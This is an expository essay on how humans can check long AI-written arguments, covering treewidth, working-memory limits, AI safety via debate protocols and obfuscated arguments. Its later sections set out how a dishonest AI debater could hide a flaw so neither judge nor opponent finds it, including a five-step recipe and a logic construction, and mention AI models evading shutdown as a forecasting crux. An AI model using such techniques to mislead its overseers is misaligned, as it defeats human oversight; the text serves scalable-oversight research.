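All these theorems assume that the graph shows every dependency. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) studies a case in which it doesn't. Each argument appeals to a value, such as safety or cost, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value higher than the attacker's. The problem is to decide whether at least one ranking makes a given argument acceptable.

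Answering this question is NP-hard even if the attack graph is a tree and no more than three arguments share a value. The tree has treewidth 1, but moving one value up or down the ranking affects every argument with that value, however far apart those arguments are in the tree. Kim and colleagues add a link between every two arguments with the same value. If the treewidth of this extended graph is below a fixed bound, an algorithm can answer the question in linear time.

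Splitting a question among separate helpers can hide dependencies in the same way. When comparing two transit systems, one helper may estimate usefulness and another cost, both using the same passenger forecast. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the risk is 1%. If both errors come from the forecast, the answers are wrong together and the risk is 10%. The argument tree looks the same in both cases. Estimating all q subclaims jointly would capture the correlation, but in one analysis of debate the work required grows like 2^(3q), as a later section explains.

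### How much a person can consider at once

A judge can write things down, so a step with thirty premises isn't necessarily a problem. It becomes difficult when the effect of each premise depends on all the others.

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this with graphs of statistical interactions. In a three-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on the values of two others. They chose these problems because people can't easily split them into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. They conclude that four variables are about the limit. This agrees with Cowan's review *The Magical Mystery Four*, which puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items.

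People may not notice when they pass the limit. According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. A judge who did this would still return a verdict, but the verdict would not show which premises the judge had ignored.

The limit of four in these experiments applies to a single judgment that nobody can split into smaller ones. A whole argument's working set can be larger, because a judge can keep more claims in written notes and look at a few at a time.

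### Programs and other real-world graphs

Software provides the best example of a value guaranteed to be small. A control-flow graph has a point for each statement in a program and a link wherever one statement can run directly after another. *All Structured Programs Have Small Tree Width and Good Register Allocation* (Thorup, 1998) proves that this graph has treewidth at most 6 for programs without "goto", a command that jumps to any chosen line. Later work found a value of 7 in some variants of C, and *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 as the bound.

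The bound comes from the language's grammar. In Cai and colleagues' version, every piece of a program, however long, connects to the rest through four points: its start, its normal end, and the exits for "break" and "continue", which leave a loop or begin its next round. Small changes to the grammar can remove the bound. *The Treewidth of Java Programs* shows that Java's labelled "break" and "continue", which can leave several nested loops at once, are in a sense as bad as "goto".

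A program can be hard to understand even if its control-flow graph has small treewidth. The graph shows which statement can run next, but it may not directly link the first line to the last, even when the last depends on a value set in the first. Compilers have to account for such dependencies separately when they decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers and which to move to slower memory. Even with treewidth at most 7, exact methods for keeping every value in a register could handle only 8 registers, half the number in a typical x86 processor, until Cai and colleagues reached 20.

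Graphs that grow without such a grammar are much more entangled. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 real graphs. These are some of their bounds:

| Graph | Points | Treewidth is at least | Treewidth is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Royal family trees | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
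| Texas roads | 1,379,917 | 5 | 189 |
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Citations among physics papers | 34,546 | 469 | 9,498 |
| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 1,007 | 19,876 |

Of these graphs, the citation network most resembles an argument. Even at the lower bound on its treewidth, a full table for the largest bag would have 2^470 rows. Citations are only a rough guide to logical dependence, since authors also cite papers for background or credit. The royal family trees show that a graph can look like a tree and still contain loops, in their case because cousins married.

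Many of these graphs have a dense core with a tree-like fringe. In road and transport networks, peeling off the fringe can leave a core with as little as a tenth of the original links. A judge could split an argument in a similar way, checking the fringe in separate pieces and using more demanding methods only on the core. In social networks, though, peeling further often makes the core larger than the original graph, because each removal adds links among the neighbours left behind.

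Maniu and colleagues also cite a contrasting case, a log of more than 15 million database queries in which nearly all had treewidth 1 and only one had treewidth 3. People and programs write queries to ask one thing at a time, whereas the data accumulate from many sources. An argument written for a judge might resemble a query more than a citation network, but this comparison alone can't establish that.

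### Mathlib

A more direct test is possible in mathematics, because software can record every premise of a formal proof. Mathlib is a large mathematics library written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted 308,129 declarations (mostly theorems and definitions) and 8,436,366 dependencies between them.

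The median declaration depends on 19 others, the mean is 27 and the maximum is 522. Lean inserted 74.2% of these dependencies automatically. When a mathematician writes a + 0 = a, for instance, Lean adds references that specify which addition and which zero are meant. The other 2,178,534 dependencies, about seven per declaration, come from the source text.

The number of times a declaration is cited varies far more than the number of declarations it cites. The median declaration is cited once, while the most cited, which is part of how Lean writes numbers, is cited 89,936 times. Other heavily cited declarations are mathematical concepts, such as the real numbers, with 26,637 citations. Li, Peng and colleagues suggest that a result can be cited any number of times, but human cognitive limits restrict how many premises one proof can use. This explanation is plausible, but the study measures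 finished proofs, not the people who wrote them. If it is right, it gives no reason to expect AI-written proofs to have the same limit.

A few hubs would add little to the treewidth, as with the shared definition, but the treewidth of Mathlib as a whole is still not small. A graph of treewidth k has fewer than k times as many links as points, so Mathlib's treewidth is at least 28 counting all recorded dependencies, and at least 8 counting only those in the source text. The true values could be much higher. About half of all the dependencies also cross between differently named areas of the library, which makes it harder to split into separate pieces.

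The recorded graph also misses some connections. To check a proof, Lean may have to unfold a definition into the definitions it is built from, through a median of 7 layers and a maximum of 60. Changing any of these definitions can break the proof even if its list of premises stays the same.

Ordinary mathematical papers record far fewer dependencies than Lean projects. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.56 per statement across 11.7 million statements from papers, compared with 29.2 in Lean projects. The extraction from papers is approximate, but errors explain little of the gap. In a sample of 500 papers, the software proposed 14,481 links, and an AI judge's corrected count was 16,227. Most of the gap between papers and Lean is probably background that authors expect their readers to supply. The average number of premises per statement can therefore be under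 2, about 7 or nearly 30, depending on what counts as a premise.

### When large treewidth does not make a problem hard

Satisfiability is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. It is NP-complete, and the standard treewidth algorithms take exponential time in the treewidth. Yet Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. Mateescu (2011) observes in *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks* that solvers take far less time than the worst-case bound based on treewidth. Ganesh and Vardi (2020) discuss this gap between worst-case and practical performance in a chapter titled *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*.

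As with the protein network, a large value therefore doesn't show that a case is hard. Szeider (2022) distinguishes structure that guarantees a worst-case running time, such as small treewidth or a small backdoor, from structure that only correlates with fast solving, such as community structure, in which variables form clusters with few links between them.

Solvers can safely use such correlations because others can check their results. If a solver finds a satisfying assignment, a simple program can verify it by substituting it into the formula, whatever shortcuts the solver took. But a human judge who evaluates a wide argument by intuition leaves no comparable proof that the verdict is right.

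### Dependency width and the five tests

All three numbers have exact definitions once the dependency graph is fixed. The difficulty lies in fixing it, as the mathematical counts show.

Machines can check with little computation when treewidth is small. When people do the checking, a small working set keeps each midpoint statement short, but the number of judgments stays small only if an opponent can find the faulty half.

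Measured treewidths are very small for program grammars and database queries, but not for citation networks and large libraries. None of these measurements concerns an argument that an AI wrote for a judge.

Confirming that a value is small is easier than finding the smallest possible value. Exact algorithms for treewidth have handled only graphs with a few dozen points. An AI could instead submit its claims in reading order and mark where each is last used. A simple program could then confirm that the list of still-needed claims never exceeds the limit and that no step cites a claim already dropped. If the judge sees only the cited premises, a step that relies on an uncited one should look incomplete. Two subanswers that share a mistaken assumption would still pass, because each looks complete by itself.

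A limit on the working set could apply to every argument an AI makes, just as a programming language's grammar applies to every program. As with depth, the rules would also have to limit the length of claims. An honest AI would find the working-set limit harder to meet if its argument were grid-like. No reordering brings the working set of a 32 × 32 grid below 32, so under a limit of 10 the AI would need a different argument for the same conclusion.

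## How many contested claims a judge must settle

A limit on the working set would rule out an argument shaped like the 32 × 32 grid, even if every claim in it is easy to check. But if an opponent finds a false claim in the grid and points to it, the judge needs to read only that claim and the two it rests on. The judge's work might therefore depend on how many claims the debaters contest, and hardly at all on the structure of the rest of the argument.

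Four numbers are easy to confuse here: the claims that are actually false, the claims the opponent disputes, the claims the judge settles, and the bits of the debate transcript that the judge reads. The argument of 1,024 steps shows how far apart they can be:

| Situation | False steps | Steps disputed | Steps judged | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless argument, dishonest opponent disputes one step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
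| One error, which the opponent finds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 300 errors, of which the opponent picks one | 300 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| One error, but the opponent disputes everything | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | at least 1,024 |

Every step has to be right, so one confirmed error is enough to reject the argument, whether or not there are 299 others. The number of disputes depends on the rules, so if the opponent may dispute only one step, the judge settles only one dispute. Of the 13 bits, ten identify the step and three give its result and the two earlier results it uses, if each result is a yes or no.

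### One path down the argument tree

In an example by Irving and colleagues, two AIs dispute how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,024 and Alice claims there are 173 primes, when there are 172. She must also state the number up to 512. If she gives the correct figure, 97, her claims imply 76 primes in the upper half, which has only 75, so Bob points to the upper half. If she says 98, Bob points to the lower half.

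Alice then splits the chosen half in the same way. A wrong total can't be the sum of two correct counts, so Bob can always point to a false count. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same method works for conclusions that hold despite a few errors, such as "exactly 900 of these 1,024 steps are sound".

The general theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. Without a debate, this algorithm can solve only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can verify a solution it could not have found, so it can decide problems in NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further round adds another level of alternation between the two debaters. With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, debate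 can decide every problem in PSPACE (those solvable with polynomial memory).

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two competing AIs chose the pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The AIs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, whereas a debater in an ordinary argument can lie about almost anything.

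The theorem also places no limit on the debaters' computing power. To debate the number of primes with up to n binary digits, an honest Alice must know the exact answer, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, that is about 10^30 steps, which is too many for any honest debater, even though the judge's work is easy.

### Cross-examination

Another drawback of halving is that Alice must describe the state of the work at every midpoint. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination as a way around this in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in 2019. The judge or a debater can question separate copies of an AI that can't communicate with one another. A copy that hasn't seen the rest of the debate can't adjust its answer to fit it, so a lie is harder to keep consistent. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to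 NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

The version most useful for oversight has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step and the earlier steps it uses.
3. The judge reads only those steps and decides whether the disputed one follows. If it does, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

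If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and an honest Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, the judge will accept any step Bob points to. Alice can't move the error after hearing Bob's objection, because she has already committed to every step.

On the 32 × 32 grid, halving might require Alice to state 320 claims, whereas under cross-examination the judge reads three. The judge's work then depends only on the number of premises in the disputed step, not on the working set. However, cross-examination requires Alice to write out the whole argument.

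### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's. If solving a problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows, and the guarantee holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The three-step protocol above achieves this.

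The result also covers tasks in which Alice has to propose a plan herself, justify it and carry it out. The time limit for these tasks applies once she has the plan, so it does not include the work of finding it.

People often disagree about a single step. In one example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because it considers it flawed. Alice predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree that the study is flawed. If Bob disputes this, real raters are asked, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

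The number of raters doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is very large. Even if a shift of one percentage point in human answers moves the final result by at most one point, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The proof only requires that this number not grow with the length of the argument, so a more careful analysis could probably reduce it a great deal.

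A more basic limitation is that a person must be able to check every step Alice writes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the same line of research, points out that the human-checkable argument may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If an AI solves a problem in a million steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that number, Alice must write a trillion steps.

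She could write her own steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes. If she has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 that a human can check, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. This shortcut fails if neither debater knows which unexpanded step is false (see the next section).

### How much of the transcript the judge reads

A judge who settles only one claim still has to find it in the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest.

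Their simplest result concerns circuits, networks of gates that each combine two true-or-false values into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge also reads the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, for a total of at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates (2^20), the judge reads at most 23 bits, while Alice writes more than a million.

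The debaters can also follow a single path from the circuit's output down to one input, as in the 2018 protocol. They take turns choosing which branch to follow, and the judge reads their choices and the final input. The judge then reads one bit more than the depth of the circuit. The two methods compare as follows:

| Circuit | One path: bits written | One path: bits read | Every gate: bits written | Every gate: bits read |
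|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving tree for 1,024 steps | 10 | 11 | 1,033 | 13 |
| Chain of 1,024 gates | 1,024 | 1,025 | 1,034 | 13 |
| 2^20 gates on 1,000 levels | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,048,596 | 23 |

Writing out every gate reduces the judge's reading from 1,025 bits to 13 for a long chain, but doesn't reduce it for a shallow tree. A deep argument can therefore take little reading to judge if one debater can write it all down.

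The main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits, for an input of n bits, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length.

To show that O(log n) bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate whose judge is an algorithm that may read the whole transcript. They then have Alice also write out every step of that algorithm, and Bob point to an error in her steps. If the algorithm takes n³ steps, Bob needs 3 · log₂ n bits to point to one of them.

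The converse rests on a counting argument. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates, which is n^a when ℓ = a · log₂ n. The debaters can skip any round the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can then list everything the judge might do, and this table serves as the hint.

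Counting also gives a lower limit on ℓ. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ is at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this limit by at most three bits. The number of judgments can therefore stay at one, but the number of bits must still grow, though slowly, because identifying a place in a longer text takes more bits.

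Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is the lower limit, and their upper bound can be several times higher. For example, the judge would read 63 bits with an n³-step judging algorithm.

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs much more than the minimum. A proof that such a problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound when the paper appeared was about 5n. The theorems also assume debaters with unlimited computing power and do not count the length of the transcript. The paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models show the same logarithmic growth.

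### Finding the error and judging it correctly

Some blockchain systems already use this kind of debate to settle disputes about computations. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) and *Dave* (2024) describe protocols for parties who disagree about the result of running a program. The parties narrow their disagreement to one step, where they agree on the machine's state before the step but not after it. A referee then carries out that step.

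At each midpoint, the parties send a hash of the state instead of the whole state. A hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if any part of the state does. The referee only has to check whether the two hashes match, and doesn't need to understand the states themselves. This works even when the states are too large to write out, but both parties must be able to recompute every state exactly. Two AIs that summarize the same research project in different words would produce different hashes even if they agreed about everything.

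One judgment can sometimes settle more than one dispute. In a protocol from *Refereed Learning* (2025), two competing AIs answer questions on the judge's behalf. The first time they disagree, the judge looks up the true answer, and from then on believes whichever AI was right. This is safe if one of the AIs is always honest and the judge makes no mistake. If the judge gets that answer wrong, they will believe the dishonest AI in every later dispute.

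All these protocols need an opponent who can find the error. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an official who drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power. Neither the laws' sponsors nor the legislators who voted for them noticed this. An opponent would need comparable legal skill to catch him.

The judge must also be reliable at the disputed step, which a dishonest debater may choose. Suppose a judge assesses 99% of steps correctly and always gets the other 1% wrong. If these mistakes are spread at random, a flawless argument of 1,024 steps contains about ten that the judge would wrongly reject, and the chance that it contains none is 0.003%. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters can predict the judge's answers, so a dishonest Bob could almost always win by pointing to one of those steps.

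Random mistakes do less harm because voting can correct them. If each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, voting on the disputed step until one answer leads by three gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time and takes fewer than four votes on average. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the voters share, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of a judge who is wrong on some set of questions as an open problem.

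### Whether real disputes narrow to a few claims

The rules of a formal debate force the debaters to narrow their dispute to one claim, but people who disagree about a complicated question may find no claim that would settle it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a strong record of predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

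The median concerned participant initially put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.1%. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change these estimates the most. Nearly all cruxes had to have an answer by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising 33.

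The crux that most reduced the groups' disagreement was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also give an invented example of a much better crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice puts the chance of such growth at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will almost agree on the risk. Nobody in the study found a crux nearly this good.

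Part of the reason is the time limit, since events before 2030 can reveal only so much about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute also notes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that people who could settle a large disagreement with one question would probably disagree less already. But the two groups' best questions had little in common. Each group would update if people it trusted changed their minds, but otherwise the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

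Several cruxes together might explain much more than 5%, but the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several answers at once. Adding up the separate effects would be misleading, because many of the events are likely to occur together.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. One remaining difference was that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A judge can't settle this difference by checking one step, because it affects how much confidence every step deserves. By the end, the groups' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

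Scientists who run joint experiments with their opponents also rarely reach a clear resolution. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

Disagreements between written arguments may reduce to a few claims more easily than disagreements between forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. Among 7,526 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, it found 19,499 conflicts between premises. Of these, 12,761 (about 1.7 per pair) were root conflicts, meaning they didn't depend on another conflict.

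Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, had three root conflicts. Four other conflicts followed from one of these, which was whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

These numbers are small, but the arguments are also short, typically with four to seven premises. The study doesn't measure whether the number of root conflicts stays small as arguments get longer, which is what matters for oversight. Across the whole debate about existential risk, one side relied on 38 causal mechanisms and the other on 32. About two-thirds of the root conflicts were forecasts or causal claims, which a judge can rarely settle by looking something up. In the full set of interviews, 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which an opponent working only from the speaker's words would have missed.

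### Contested claims and the five tests

The number of claims a judge settles is exactly defined, and the judge can confirm it by counting. Depth and width are properties of an argument, but this number is a property of a debate, so the same argument can lead to one dispute in one debate and a thousand in another.

Checking takes less work when fewer claims are contested. With k disputes over a circuit, the judge makes k judgments and reads at most k · (log₂(size) + 3) bits. For the verdict to be right, the opponent has to find a real error if there is one, and the judge has to recognize it.

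The rules can keep k at one for any output that an AI can write out in checkable steps, which might include a contract or a calculation. The forecasting study suggests that predictions about the distant future may not fit this form, because much of the disagreement can remain after any single question is answered.

An AI can't increase the number of claims the judge must settle by choosing a different argument, but it can choose one whose errors are hard to find. A limit of one dispute then helps the AI, because an opponent who doesn't know where the error is gets only one guess. Allowing 100 disputes over the 1,024 steps would raise the chance of finding a single false step to only about 10%, and would give the judge 100 times as much work.

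## When neither debater can find the flaw

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Bob may be certain that Alice's conclusion is wrong and still not know which of her steps to dispute. This is the main objection to relying on a small number of contested claims.

Barnes and colleagues found the problem at OpenAI in 2019, in a physics puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes argued both sides. The honest argument was that, without friction, the distances must be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

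### The human debates

In these experiments, people who understood a question well stood in for powerful AIs. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters were members of the research team and paid contractors. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles that need little calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same.

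The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so the researchers began to screen them. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

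Rule changes such as cross-examination dealt with several dishonest tactics, but in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could not fix one of them, the obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the errors except to look over every claim.

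### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit product of two secret primes, and RSA encryption relies on such numbers being too hard to factor.

It is easy to show that RSA-2048 isn't prime. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the test doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. For RSA-2048, this test takes a computer about 2,000 squarings.

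Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,024 intervals, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that each one contains none. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. But at most two intervals contain a factor, so if he picks one at random, he has at most a 0.2% chance of being right. Even if he picks correctly, the interval contains far too many numbers to check one by one, and Alice can divide it again.

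If Bob could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor, he would find it after about a thousand halvings. So to refute Alice reliably, he would have to be able to factor the number. Alice can't factor it either, but she can make her claims without knowing which one is false.

Bob's proof that the test is valid has several steps, and Alice can also say that one of them must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. The judge then hears the same objection from both sides.

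Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob might convince the judge that proving the test valid is much easier than factoring. Failing to find an error would then be good evidence for his proof but not for Alice's. His proof is also short enough to check in full. The physics arguments worry them more because the dishonest ones look much more like the honest ones.

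### How to build an obfuscated argument

The method for ordinary language is simple:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim would help support the answer even if it were false, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
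4. Argue that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
5. Defend each of these new claims in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

An example in formal logic shows how an argument can hide its error. To argue for a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

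She then picks another such statement, B, and defends A with two claims: "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Both are true if A is true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. She can split "if A, then F" in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A debater who knows nothing about the statements she picked can only give each claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

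### Finding a flaw by random checks

If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he can check steps at random. With one flaw among N steps, k different checks find it with probability k/N. If a fraction f of the steps is flawed, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so k checks find at least one flaw with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Flawed steps | Chance that 100 checks find a flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
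|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10% | 973 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 950,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 950 billion |
| 1%, in a very long argument | 63% | 299 |
| 10%, in a very long argument | over 99.99% | 29 |

These checks use computing time, not human time. An AI could easily check all 1,024 steps, but perhaps not a trillion. More checks also don't help if the steps are questions that neither debater can answer, as with the large intervals in the factoring example.

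Going down the tree at random is no better than checking leaves at random, because each random choice between two halves misses about half of the errors that Bob could still have caught. Alice can also make an error harder to find by spreading it across smaller ranges. In the previous section, Bob could refute a wrong count of primes because he knew the exact count for every range. If both debaters can only estimate the counts for large ranges, Alice can overstate the count for a large range by eight, for each half by four, for each quarter by two, and for each eighth by one. By the time the ranges are small enough to count exactly, her figure for the range under discussion is probably correct.

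Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument in two cases. Either the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw by searching, or it is robust, meaning that only many flaws could overturn its conclusion. "Small" is relative to the computation available in training, so the argument can still be far too long for a person to search.

In complexity terms, this reduces what debate can do from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to MA. MA is the class of problems for which a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify a written proof. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to verify this way.

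A judge shouldn't reject a robust argument at the first flaw, but has to estimate how common the flaws are. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 10% of the steps are wrong, and 1% of the steps are wrong in an honest argument for it. A judge who ran the 29 checks in the table and rejected at the first flaw would reject this honest argument about a quarter of the time.

In iterated amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The resulting tree may give a wrong answer, and there may be no way to tell it from a good tree without unpacking the whole thing.

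### Whether honest arguments are equally fragile

A judge could defeat obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw. This is harmful only if the judge also rejects many correct answers. The objection therefore needs three premises: honest arguments are often as long and as easy to overturn as obfuscated ones, a judge can't tell the two apart, and the AI's own concepts don't help it find the error.

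The evidence that honest arguments are long and fragile comes from two honest trees that Barnes and Christiano published for comparison. A tree already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was expanded. In the tree about icebergs, more than 20 claims had led to only one leaf.

The debaters gave probabilities for their claims, and at the leaves they hardly disagreed. The largest gap was between almost 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. Such small differences matter when every claim has to be right. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74%. At 96% each, it falls to 29%.

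People's confidence may also be a poor guide at this level. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Honest arguments can be long because experts often know things for reasons that are hard to explain. A physicist may rely on intuition from hundreds of earlier problems, but in a debate they have to justify that intuition or do without it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

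But two unfinished trees are little evidence about arguments in general, and a shorter or more robust argument for the same answer might exist. Barnes later raised this possibility in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a newer protocol. Barnes wrote that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

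Barnes also thinks it is easy to find cases where no compact and robust argument exists. Christiano suggested one in which a model learns to translate a language without seeing any translated examples. Its translations may be correct, but they are based on patterns in a huge amount of text. Nobody has measured how common such cases are.

### Whether a judge can tell them apart

Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is very unlikely, and another who thinks there is probably one somewhere. A few random checks will usually show no difference, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct, as is every step the judge checks in the honest one.

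One response is to debate whether the argument is obfuscated. When this was suggested in the discussion below *Debate update*, the reply was that it is the obvious next step, but a debater's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will become messy and another will be clean, without being able to prove it to the judge. It is also unclear how well the flaws were hidden from other experts, because the researchers hadn't systematically shown those experts the transcripts.

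*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way for Bob to expose claims that Alice can't check. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy wrongly answers no, Bob can reveal the prime in that interval. But the copy could answer that it doesn't know, and nobody has found a good rule for when this should count against Alice's original claims. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob also can't feasibly create a test question whose answer he knows.

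Li and colleagues proved that better debate rules can't remove the difficulty if human judgment is a black box. When a single wrong leaf would overturn the conclusion, finding it takes roughly as many questions as there are leaves. This supports the premise for debaters who can learn about a claim only by asking the judge or predicting the answer. The result doesn't apply if the debaters can use a pattern in the judge's answers.

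### Whether the AI's own concepts help

An AI that can answer a question quickly may have concepts that also help it find the error in a bad argument. A mathematician who understands why the primality test works can often see immediately that a proposed lemma is false. The same understanding doesn't help with the intervals in the factoring example. An obfuscated argument succeeds when its structure is so far from what the debaters understand that they can't see which branch is wrong.

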